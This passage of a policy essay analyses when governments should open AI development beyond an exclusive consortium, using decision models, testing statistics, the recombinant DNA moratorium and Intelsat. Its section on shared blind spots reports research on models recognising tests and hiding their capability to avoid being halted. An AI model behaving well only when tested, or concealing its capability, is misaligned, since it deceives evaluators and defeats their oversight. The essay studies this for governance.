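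Regulators have begun to allow this kind of reasoning. In January 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance on trials that use Bayesian statistics, which it summarises in *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026). According to a statistics blog post, *fda guidance on bayesian clinical trials* (2026), the draft still starts with the usual limits on false positives. But if the agency and a company agree to set those limits aside, they can define a trial's success by its benefits and risks or by decision theory.

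The precedent shows that a regulator can publish its view of both errors and derive a standard from it. AI would be a much harder case, because the FDA has records of millions of patients and can withdraw a drug that turns out to be harmful, and patients can refuse a drug they consider too risky.

### People who do not exist yet

The mathematician Olle Häggström was dismayed that Bostrom, who had done so much to draw attention to future generations, left them out of his paper. Häggström complains in *Full speed ahead!* that the paper's stated limits give Bostrom deniability, because he can answer objections to its reckless conclusions by saying that they aren't his recommendations, only what follows from one perspective.

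Bostrom told readers online that he doesn't endorse that perspective as the whole truth. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and that philosophers can learn from studying the parts separately. This is a reasonable way to do philosophy, and his paper disclaims any particular policy. But a government that adopted his formula as its standard would be treating that perspective as complete.

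Even slight concern for future people greatly changes the result. One reader reprogrammed the model and assumed that people alive today would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, that sacrifice extends the wait from about 9 years to about 22 and halves the risk at launch, from 32% to 16%.

Jones found an exception when he gave the future more weight and assumed that AI would halve the death rate. The acceptable risk then rose above 90%, because every later generation would live longer too. But his model compares using AI now with never using it. If governments waited ten years to open development, later generations would still get nearly all the benefit, so the result gives governments little reason to hurry.

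### Guesswork in the numbers

Nobody has measured how fast research reduces the risk of catastrophe. A government that believed research cuts the risk by 5% a year would tolerate three times as much risk as one that believed 20%. Jones's results can be even more sensitive to assumptions. In a simpler model, AI raises growth to 10% but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. Jones calculates that if this risk is 1% and γ is 1, society should use the AI for 40 years, accepting a total extinction risk of one in three, but if the yearly risk is 2%, it should shut the AI down immediately.

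Bostrom assumes a death rate of 2.5% a year, which would mean about 200 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the true number. He uses this rate because, held constant, it gives people an average of 40 more years of life. But real deaths come mostly in old age, so fewer people would die during a short wait. The condition for the best date depends on the death rate at each moment, and at today's rate of 0.76%, the tolerated risks fall from 32%, 10% and 3% to about 12%, 3% and 1%. They would rise during a long wait, as people now alive grew older, but a government considering a delay of a few years should use the lower figures.

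The calculations can also be wrong. Houlden's extension of Jones's paper (2024), also titled *The AI Dilemma*, calculated how long society should pause before using AI. In August 2025, Houlden disclosed that an error in the code had stopped it from finding the best answer. Correcting the error changed the result from no pause to a pause in some cases.

Any date a government chooses for opening implies some view of the same quantities, so it can't avoid guesswork by refusing to calculate. But the best date depends mainly on how many percentage points of risk another year would remove, which is easier to judge than the total risk. Experts who can't agree whether the total is 3% or 30% may still agree that nobody has a research plan likely to reduce it much before the next review.

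### Extreme outcomes

In work on climate change published in 2009, the economist Martin Weitzman argued that very unlikely disasters can dominate a comparison of costs and benefits. Suppose that a loss ten times as large is only ever five times less likely. A loss of 1 with a probability of 10% adds 0.1 to the expected loss, a loss of 10 with a probability of 2% adds 0.2, and a loss of 100 with a probability of 0.4% adds 0.4. The sum grows without limit, so society should pay almost anything to reduce the danger. This result depends on disasters too rare for anyone to have studied. Capping the worst loss makes the sum finite, but the answer then depends on the cap.

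The person-affecting view seems to limit the possible loss, because people can't lose more to extinction than the rest of their lives. But AI could do worse things than kill people. Several of Bostrom's readers raised the possibility of permanent servitude under AI or the people who controlled it. If a failed launch were as bad as 1,400 good years are good, the tolerated risk would halve, from 10% to 5% in the case where risk is falling by 20% a year. If it were ten times as bad, the tolerated risk would be below 1%.

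Extremely good outcomes have no such effect on the timing model. Raising life expectancy after a launch from 1,400 years to a million barely changes the 10%, because people who expect a wonderful future still want to make sure they reach it. This kind of cost-balancing standard is therefore much more sensitive to speculation about horrors than about utopias.

Weitzman's argument doesn't always favour keeping development exclusive, since exclusivity could also end in permanent tyranny. It counts most strongly against letting a single expected-loss figure settle the matter. A panel should report how much of its estimate comes from the most extreme cases, so that ministers can see how the estimate would change without them.

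### Risk without consent

In a footnote, Bostrom suggests that the probability of catastrophe could be read more generally as the expected share of the population that dies. A reader pointed out that, on this reading, if a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone is barely worthwhile, so is killing 97% of people for certain to give the other 3% another 1,400 years, a trade hardly anyone would accept.

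Bostrom replied that the now-or-never model was meant only to show when a launch raises life expectancy, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He added that there may be moral reasons to treat killing people differently from allowing technology to progress. A lottery would also leave people with radically unequal lives, even if they all started with the same chance.

The reader answered that the timing models have the same problem with smaller numbers, such as 32%. Anyone who cares at all about future generations should think a 32% chance of extinction is worse than the certain death of 32% of people, because the survivors could rebuild. Jones concedes a similar point about his own model, which treats the two as equally bad, and says that people who think otherwise would set lower limits on risk.

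The comparison doesn't prove that imposing a risk is the same as killing. Governments build roads knowing that some people will die on them. But each person's risk of dying on the road is small, and nearly everybody uses the roads. Even a 3% risk of extinction amounts to about 250 million expected deaths, mostly of people who had no say in the decision.

Häggström says that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent, which he regards as a central failing. The surgery analogy makes the omission conspicuous, since surgeons normally ask for the patient's consent. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, but thinks that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He doubts that most people would accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000, and overruling them for their own good would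 be paternalistic.

His proposal would constrain a cost-balancing standard without replacing it. Voters would still need to know the odds, and their consent wouldn't make a bad risk worth taking. Keeping development closed also imposes a decision on people who haven't agreed to it, including patients who would gladly take the risk for a chance of a cure.

A vote wouldn't resolve that conflict. Suppose people voted on whether to launch when the risk was 15% and falling by 20% a year. By the basic formula, someone with ten years left should vote to launch, while the average person, with 40 years left, should vote to wait almost two years, until the risk reached 10%. The dying would probably lose the vote. Governments could offer them early access to the consortium's experimental treatments, which each patient could accept or refuse without putting anyone else at risk.

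## From required confidence to evidence, review and staged opening

Suppose governments agree to end exclusivity once they are 99.9% confident that opening is safe. They then need evidence strong enough to justify that confidence, whether they chose the figure out of precaution or by weighing costs. They also have to decide how often to review the evidence, whether to open everything at once, and what happens if they can't agree.

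### How many tests it would take

To update the odds that opening is safe, governments multiply their prior odds by the likelihood ratio of the evidence. If they start at even odds and want 99.9% confidence, which is odds of 999 to 1, they need a likelihood ratio of about 1,000.

For simplicity, suppose that opening is safe exactly when the consortium's alignment methods work, and that a system always passes a certain kind of test if the methods work but passes half the time if they don't. Each pass then has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.5, or 2. If the tests are independent, meaning that an unsafe system's result on one doesn't change its chance of passing the next, ten passes have a combined ratio of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which is just enough.

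Real tests would also fail some good methods. If a system passes each test with 90% probability when the methods work, each pass multiplies the odds that they work by only 1.8, and governments need 12 passes. Even when the methods work, the system has only a 28% chance of passing 12 tests in a row, so a government that insisted on a perfect record would usually keep development closed when it could safely have opened it. It would do better to count failures as evidence too. Each failure divides the odds by five, and about three more passes make up for it. This works only if testers report every failure, including those they would rather blame on a faulty test.

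Testers can also run many trials and look for failures. If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After 3,000 such trials the limit is 0.1%, because a system that failed once in 1,000 trials on average would have about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 without a failure (0.999³⁰⁰⁰). Lowering the limit to 0.01% takes 30,000 trials without a failure.

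This does not mean that opening has a 99.9% chance of being safe. A system that handled a million requests a day with a failure rate of 0.1% would fail 1,000 times a day, and the harm would depend on what it was doing when it failed. The trials also have to resemble real use, but nobody can safely run 3,000 trials of the most important case, in which a system more capable than its testers has a real opportunity to take control.

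### Blind spots that tests share

The calculation for ten tests assumed they were independent. Suppose instead there is a 1% chance that the tests share a blind spot that would let an unsafe system pass all of them, however many there were. The probability that an unsafe system passes ten tests is then 0.01 + 0.99/1,024, or about 1.1%. The likelihood ratio drops from 1,024 to about 91, and confidence reaches 98.9%. A thousand more tests would raise it only to 99.0%.

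The table shows how many passes are needed for 99.9% confidence if there is no blind spot, and the highest confidence that any number of passes could give if there is one. It uses the simple test that good methods always pass.

| Starting confidence | Likelihood ratio needed for 99.9% | Passes needed if tests are independent | Highest confidence with a 1% blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18,981 | 15 | 84% |
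| 50% | 999 | 10 | 99.0% |
| 90% | 111 | 7 | 99.89% |

Even a government that starts at 90% confidence never quite reaches 99.9%. One that starts at even odds would have to know that the chance of a shared blind spot was below about 0.1% to get there, and it can't establish that by running the same tests again.

An AI model that can distinguish tests from real use could create this kind of blind spot by behaving well whenever it recognised a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models transcripts of conversations and coding sessions and asked which came from tests. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The newest model from each of three leading companies beat that company's older ones. Researchers had already found in 2025 that leading models could recognise tests much better than chance. *Evaluation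 Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) extends the finding to 37 models that anyone can download.

Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise a test when asked to look for one, not whether models act on that knowledge unprompted. But they cite experiments in which altering a model's internal signals of being in a test changed its safety-related behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside organisation declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being in a test so often that the results were unreliable.

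Tests may become less informative once important decisions depend on them. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) treats AI systems as if they pursued goals and assumes people would halt any system they knew to be highly capable. If a system gains V by continuing and evaluators detect concealment with probability η, the system benefits from hiding its capability whenever it gives up less than (1 − η)V to do so. Even if evaluators caught 90% of concealment, a system would still benefit from hiding if it gave up less than a tenth of V.

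In Mohseni's model, if highly capable systems are fairly rare, all of them hide their capability, whether aligned or not. The tests then provide no evidence about capability, and concealment isn't a sign of misalignment. The result concerns capability tests, but a consortium that shut down or retrained every system that failed an alignment test would create a similar incentive to pass.

Governments could gain more from a different kind of evidence than from more tests. Suppose researchers learned to inspect a model's internal workings, and this method also had a 1% chance of missing an unsafe system altogether. If the two methods' blind spots were independent, the chance of both missing the system would be 0.01%, and confidence could rise from even odds to 99.99%. The blind spots might not be independent, though, because the same mistaken idea of how superintelligence would behave could mislead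 both the people who wrote the tests and those who inspected the model.

### Thresholds that no evidence can reach

If the best available evidence can support at most 99% confidence in alignment, requiring 99.9% before ending exclusive development amounts to a permanent ban on outside development. Governments might not notice, because they would keep funding tests and holding reviews, and the evidence would fall slightly short each time.

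Governments can overlook how much people lose from such a ban when each vote to extend it looks sensible. Suppose a catastrophe is 1,000 times as bad as a closed year, and staying closed carries no other risk. At 99% confidence, opening has an expected loss equal to ten closed years. Waiting a year means losing only one, so governments wait. If nobody learns anything that year, they face the same choice again and vote the same way. After about ten years, they have lost as much as they expected to lose by opening at the start, and the ban continues.

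A government that expects this should compare the risk of opening with the whole length of the ban. To justify staying closed for 30 years because of a 1% risk, it has to believe that a catastrophe is more than 3,000 times as bad as a closed year. Someone who gives great weight to future generations may well believe that. Someone who counts only people now alive, with 40 years left each, would have to believe that a closed year takes less than five days of life from each person.

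Governments that choose a threshold that evidence cannot meet should call their policy a ban, so that states and companies don't join or pay for research in the false hope that development will open up. An openly indefinite ban is a respectable position. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in a 2025 book that superintelligence would kill everyone, propose a treaty of unlimited duration, although Bostrom notes that they seem to favour building superintelligence after a very long delay.

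Nobody knows how much confidence the evidence could eventually support. A threshold that looks unreachable in 2030 might be reachable in 2040 if researchers learn to interpret models' internal workings, and a treaty that declared the ban permanent might discourage them from trying. The consortium could instead publish, along with its threshold, a description of findings that would meet it and an estimate of the most confidence current methods could produce. If nobody could describe such findings even in outline, governments would have no good reason to keep calling the arrangement temporary.

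### The value of deciding later

Economists have studied a similar choice about land. A government that preserves a valley today can still develop it later, but it can't reverse the development. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) introduced the idea that a planner who expects to learn more should assign extra value to preserving the land. Economists call this extra amount option value, or quasi-option value.

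Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, derives it in a few steps. A planner who has to settle today what to do next year compares the average results of the two choices and takes the better one. A planner who can wait for the facts takes the better choice in each case, and averages those results instead. For exclusivity, the difference is

option value = E[max(open, closed)] − max(E[open], E[closed]),

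where E means the average, weighted by probability. It can't be negative, because a planner who learns more is always free to ignore it.

In the earlier example, governments were 95% sure that opening was safe, and research was certain to reveal the truth. The option value in that case is the full 5D that waiting avoids. Governments should wait whenever the option value exceeds their losses from staying closed in the meantime, even if opening now looks better than never opening.

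Waiting is not always the better choice. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, defend the concept of option value against critics but stress that a planner who has counted it properly may still be right to develop at once. The OECD adds that spending on a policy can also be irreversible, as when a fishing company buys boats that have no other use. A consortium would spend heavily on data centres and inspectors, and would then have an interest in protecting that investment.

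Besides the deaths and the risk of a lasting seizure of power, waiting could leave governments unable to open development gradually. As long as building an advanced system takes thousands of chips, they can license five developers and keep out the rest. If they wait until a few dozen chips are enough, they may have to choose between opening development to everyone and trying to enforce a ban that no longer works.

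Option value also depends on how people learn. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish learning that happens without development from learning that requires it. Biologists can study a valley's plants without building anything, but an oil company must drill to find out whether a field holds oil. If learning requires development, the case for some development is stronger. How much development is needed depends on how quickly the first steps yield information.

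While everyone else stays out of AI development, the consortium can investigate whether alignment methods work, but it can't learn in the same way whether outside companies would use those methods carefully or whether inspectors would notice if they didn't. Governments could wait 20 years without learning more about how those companies and inspectors would behave.

### Bostrom's testing model

Bostrom adds safety tests to his model of when to launch superintelligence. At the start, the chance that launching the system would kill everyone could be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Each is equally likely, so the average is 50%. Safety work then reduces the danger, quickly at first and more slowly later.

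Each time safety work has cut the risk by another 20%, researchers run a test, which a system with a risk of r fails with probability r. Researchers update their beliefs with Bayes' theorem, and every few weeks they choose whether to launch or wait. Such tests can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk, but they are better at finding systems with a very high risk.

By the first test, the average risk has fallen from 50% to 40%. Passing that test lowers it to about 24%, and failing raises it to about 64%. The system has a 39% chance of passing the first five tests, which would bring the average risk down to about 4%. Safety work alone would have lowered it only to 16% by then.

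Bostrom compares the best policy that uses these tests with the best launch date fixed in advance. The testing policy launches systems early if they keep passing and delays them if they keep failing. It does better in every scenario he tries, sometimes by shortening the average wait and sometimes by lowering the risk at launch. The percentage gains in expected utility look small, which Bostrom attributes mainly to the tests being infrequent and each revealing little.

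His model also assumes that a dangerous system can't recognise the tests and that the tests don't all miss the same dangers. Even under these favourable assumptions, passing tests could never raise confidence above the level warranted for the safest system in the model. That system starts with a risk of 1%, and it would take eleven successive 20% reductions to bring this below 0.1%. Governments with a strict threshold therefore need safety work as well as good test results.

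The model supports including a rule for responding to evidence in the treaty, instead of relying on a date alone. Bostrom warns that testing is valuable only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results. A consortium whose members had already made up their minds would gain little from testing.

Governments also can't reconsider every few weeks. With reviews every three years, evidence that arrived at a random moment would wait a year and a half on average for a vote. But if members could call a vote whenever they liked, those who wanted to open could keep trying until they won. If each vote had an independent 5% chance of opening development by mistake, twelve quarterly votes would have a 46% chance of doing so at least once. A treaty could keep the regular reviews and allow extra ones only when an independent panel confirmed that important new evidence had appeared. It should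 also let governments tighten restrictions between reviews, since bad news may be more urgent than good.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Biologists once lifted a moratorium in stages. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten other American scientists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. Some would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. Others would have put DNA from animal viruses, including tumour-causing ones, into bacteria. The signatories acknowledged that they had few data on the hazards.

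They asked for a delay until scientists had either evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to keep the molecules from spreading. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and relied on containment. They still did not know how dangerous the experiments were, but they could require stricter precautions for the ones that looked riskier.

| Date | What researchers could do |
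|---|---|
| July 1974 | None of the experiments that the letter named, if they complied |
| February 1975 | Most experiments, with precautions that rose with the estimated danger; the riskiest remained off limits |
| June 1976 | Much the same, under guidelines from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with four levels of laboratory containment and three of biological containment |
| 1978 to the early 1980s | More and more, as the NIH lowered containment levels and exempted most experiments |

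Biological containment meant using bacteria that survived poorly outside the laboratory, so an escape would matter less. Meanwhile, to study the danger itself, NIH researchers in a maximum-containment laboratory put DNA from polyoma, a mouse virus that can cause tumours, into bacteria and exposed mice to them. The bacteria proved far less infectious than the virus. Results like this helped justify relaxing the rules later, and a complete ban on such experiments would have made them impossible to obtain.

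The scientists therefore resumed work before they had shown it was safe, and gathered much of the evidence afterwards under restrictions. The general moratorium lasted about seven months. If they had insisted on showing the work was safe first, it might have lasted years, although the dangers they feared never materialised.

An AI consortium should be careful about drawing comfort from this. Biologists could weaken their bacteria and test them on mice, but nobody knows how to make a superintelligence that is reliably too weak to escape, and there is no equivalent of a mouse to test it on. The scientists also had an interest in resuming their own research, and some critics objected that they were writing rules for themselves. They concentrated on accidents and left biological weapons off the agenda at Asilomar, while the Soviet Union was starting a secret programme that would use genetic engineering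 to make such weapons. A staged opening could repeat that omission if it dealt with accidents but not misuse.

### Opening AI development in stages

Governments could open AI development gradually by limiting how many developers may build advanced systems, how capable those systems may be, or who may use them. These limits address different dangers.

| What governments limit | Danger it mainly reduces | What they could learn |
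|---|---|---|
| Number of developers | Carelessness | How often developers skip safeguards, and whether inspectors notice |
| Capability of the systems | Alignment methods that fail on stronger systems | Whether the methods still work slightly beyond the level already tested |
| Who may use the systems | Misuse | How often users get round the safeguards |

A small stage can be worthwhile even when full opening isn't. Suppose, for illustration, that staying closed until the next review would do harm D, and that a catastrophe would be 100 times as bad. If full opening would admit 50 developers and add two percentage points to the risk of catastrophe over that period, its expected harm would be 2D, which is more than the D it would avoid. If governments licensed only five developers and the added risk shrank in proportion, the expected harm would be 0.2D. Five competing companies might well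 provide half the benefits of 50, worth 0.5D, so governments should license them.

That reasoning holds when the risk is carelessness, because fewer developers make fewer mistakes. It fails if alignment methods don't work on stronger systems, since a single developer that built such a system could cause the catastrophe. Governments worried mainly about that failure should raise the capability limit in small steps, however many developers they license. Small steps help only if problems appear gradually. If the methods work up to some capability level and then fail suddenly, the step past that level is as dangerous as full opening.

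Businesses often run trials of this kind. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a company that can adopt AI at once, wait, or run a pilot. The pilot costs a limited amount, and the company learns something about its own operations that it wouldn't learn by waiting, while remaining free to abandon the idea. The paper cautions that a series of decisions is a real option only if the company has a credible right to proceed, a limited downside, and a genuine choice later. A stage in opening AI development has a limited downside only if inspectors could stop the developers before a mistake became irreversible.

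A good record in an early stage would also be weaker evidence than it looked. If five developers worked for two years without a serious lapse, governments would have ten developer-years of experience. But even if each developer had a 26% chance of a serious lapse each year, there would still be about a 5% chance of a record that clean, so governments could rule out only a very high rate of lapses. They would learn faster by counting smaller violations, such as skipped tests or late reports, which should be more common. However, a company that files its reports on time might still be reckless about something more important.

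Before issuing the first licence, governments should write the conditions for moving between stages, including moving back. Once companies had customers and investors, a government would face much more resistance to returning to an earlier stage than to going forward. If governments were unwilling to revoke five licences when the conditions required it, they wouldn't be ready to issue 50.

### If governments cannot agree

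A treaty has to specify what happens when a review ends without agreement. Exclusivity could last until members voted to lift it, or it could lapse unless they voted to renew it. Suppose nine governments decide by a two-thirds majority, so six must agree. Any four could then block a decision, which would keep development closed under the first rule and open it under the second.

| | Lasts until lifted | Lapses unless renewed |
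|---|---|---|
| What four of the nine can do | Keep development closed | Open development |
| Error it favours | Prolonged exclusivity | Premature opening |
| If alignment research goes slowly | The delay grows | The risk at opening grows |

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) compares two ways to regulate a single AI company. A regulator can limit the monthly risk of catastrophe and let the delay vary, or fix how the company divides its computing power, which sets the dates and lets the risk vary. Under a risk limit, the delay depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody knows in advance. In Gan's main scenario, development is delayed by 12 months if the research is as productive as assumed, 25 months if it is half as productive, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. Gan drew the scenario from the AI Futures Project's judgements, so the exact figures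 are speculative, but they show how a plan to wait one year for evidence could become a wait of more than four years.

A default applies only when members fail to agree, so governments should choose it by asking how safe opening would be in a typical deadlock. Suppose members usually deadlock at 98% confidence, and a catastrophe would be 100 times as bad as another closed period. Letting exclusivity lapse would then have an expected loss about twice that of staying closed, so exclusivity should continue until members agree to end it. At 99.5% confidence, the expected loss from a lapse would be half that of staying closed, and a lapse would be the better default. Confidence would probably be low in a consortium's early years, and a rule that opened development because four governments disagreed would be reckless.

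A lasting default is dangerous because nobody may ever feel obliged to lift it. Bostrom fears endless postponement by an international body, but thinks competition between developers would normally prevent it. An exclusive consortium would have deliberately removed that competition.

Governments could change the default as evidence improved. While confidence was below, say, 95%, exclusivity might last until members lifted it, and above that level it might expire unless they renewed it. If they failed to renew it, the treaty could admit only a few inspected developers at first. This would put pressure on members who wanted to stay closed, without letting one missed vote open development to everyone.

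Governments could also respond to a deadlock by suspending the consortium's work on stronger systems while keeping the ban on outsiders, as they might if the consortium neglected research. Members who profited from the monopoly would then have a reason to reach a decision. But the public would lose some of the consortium's work during the suspension, and members who wanted a complete halt could get one by refusing to agree.

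### Intelsat's interim agreement

Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites, began with a temporary monopoly. Its members signed an interim agreement in 1964, reproduced in *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1966). A committee had to report by 1 January 1969, recommending permanent terms, and the United States had to call a conference within three months of receiving the report. Members were to aim for permanent terms by 1 January 1970, but Article XV kept the interim terms in force until permanent ones replaced them.

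According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the committee reported on time in December 1968, and the conference opened on time the following February. The negotiations lasted until 1971, and the permanent agreements took effect in February 1973, three years late. Meanwhile, the United States kept its majority of the votes. It had wanted the interim terms to last as long as possible so it could make the most of its technological lead.

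Still, the deadlines probably helped. They required members to produce a report covering the full range of opinion and to start negotiating, and the United States eventually gave up a great deal. The permanent agreements capped its share of the votes at 40% and took management of the network away from an American company. They also provided a procedure for setting up separate satellite systems, which the interim terms had not allowed. If the interim terms had been set to expire in 1970, members might have reached a deal sooner, or the network might have lost its legal basis while people were relying on it.

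Intelsat's history is less encouraging for AI because everyone there expected the American lead to shrink, which gave the Europeans a reason to accept poor terms for a few years and then renegotiate. Forethought notes that the United States might be less willing to make such a trade over AI if its dominance were growing. Under exclusivity, the ban would help widen the consortium's lead, so the members who controlled it could become harder to bargain with at every review. The draft AI treaty modelled on Intelsat sets a firm date for new terms, but countries that join a consortium without controlling it should also insist on settling the default and the voting rules before they sign, while the others still need them.
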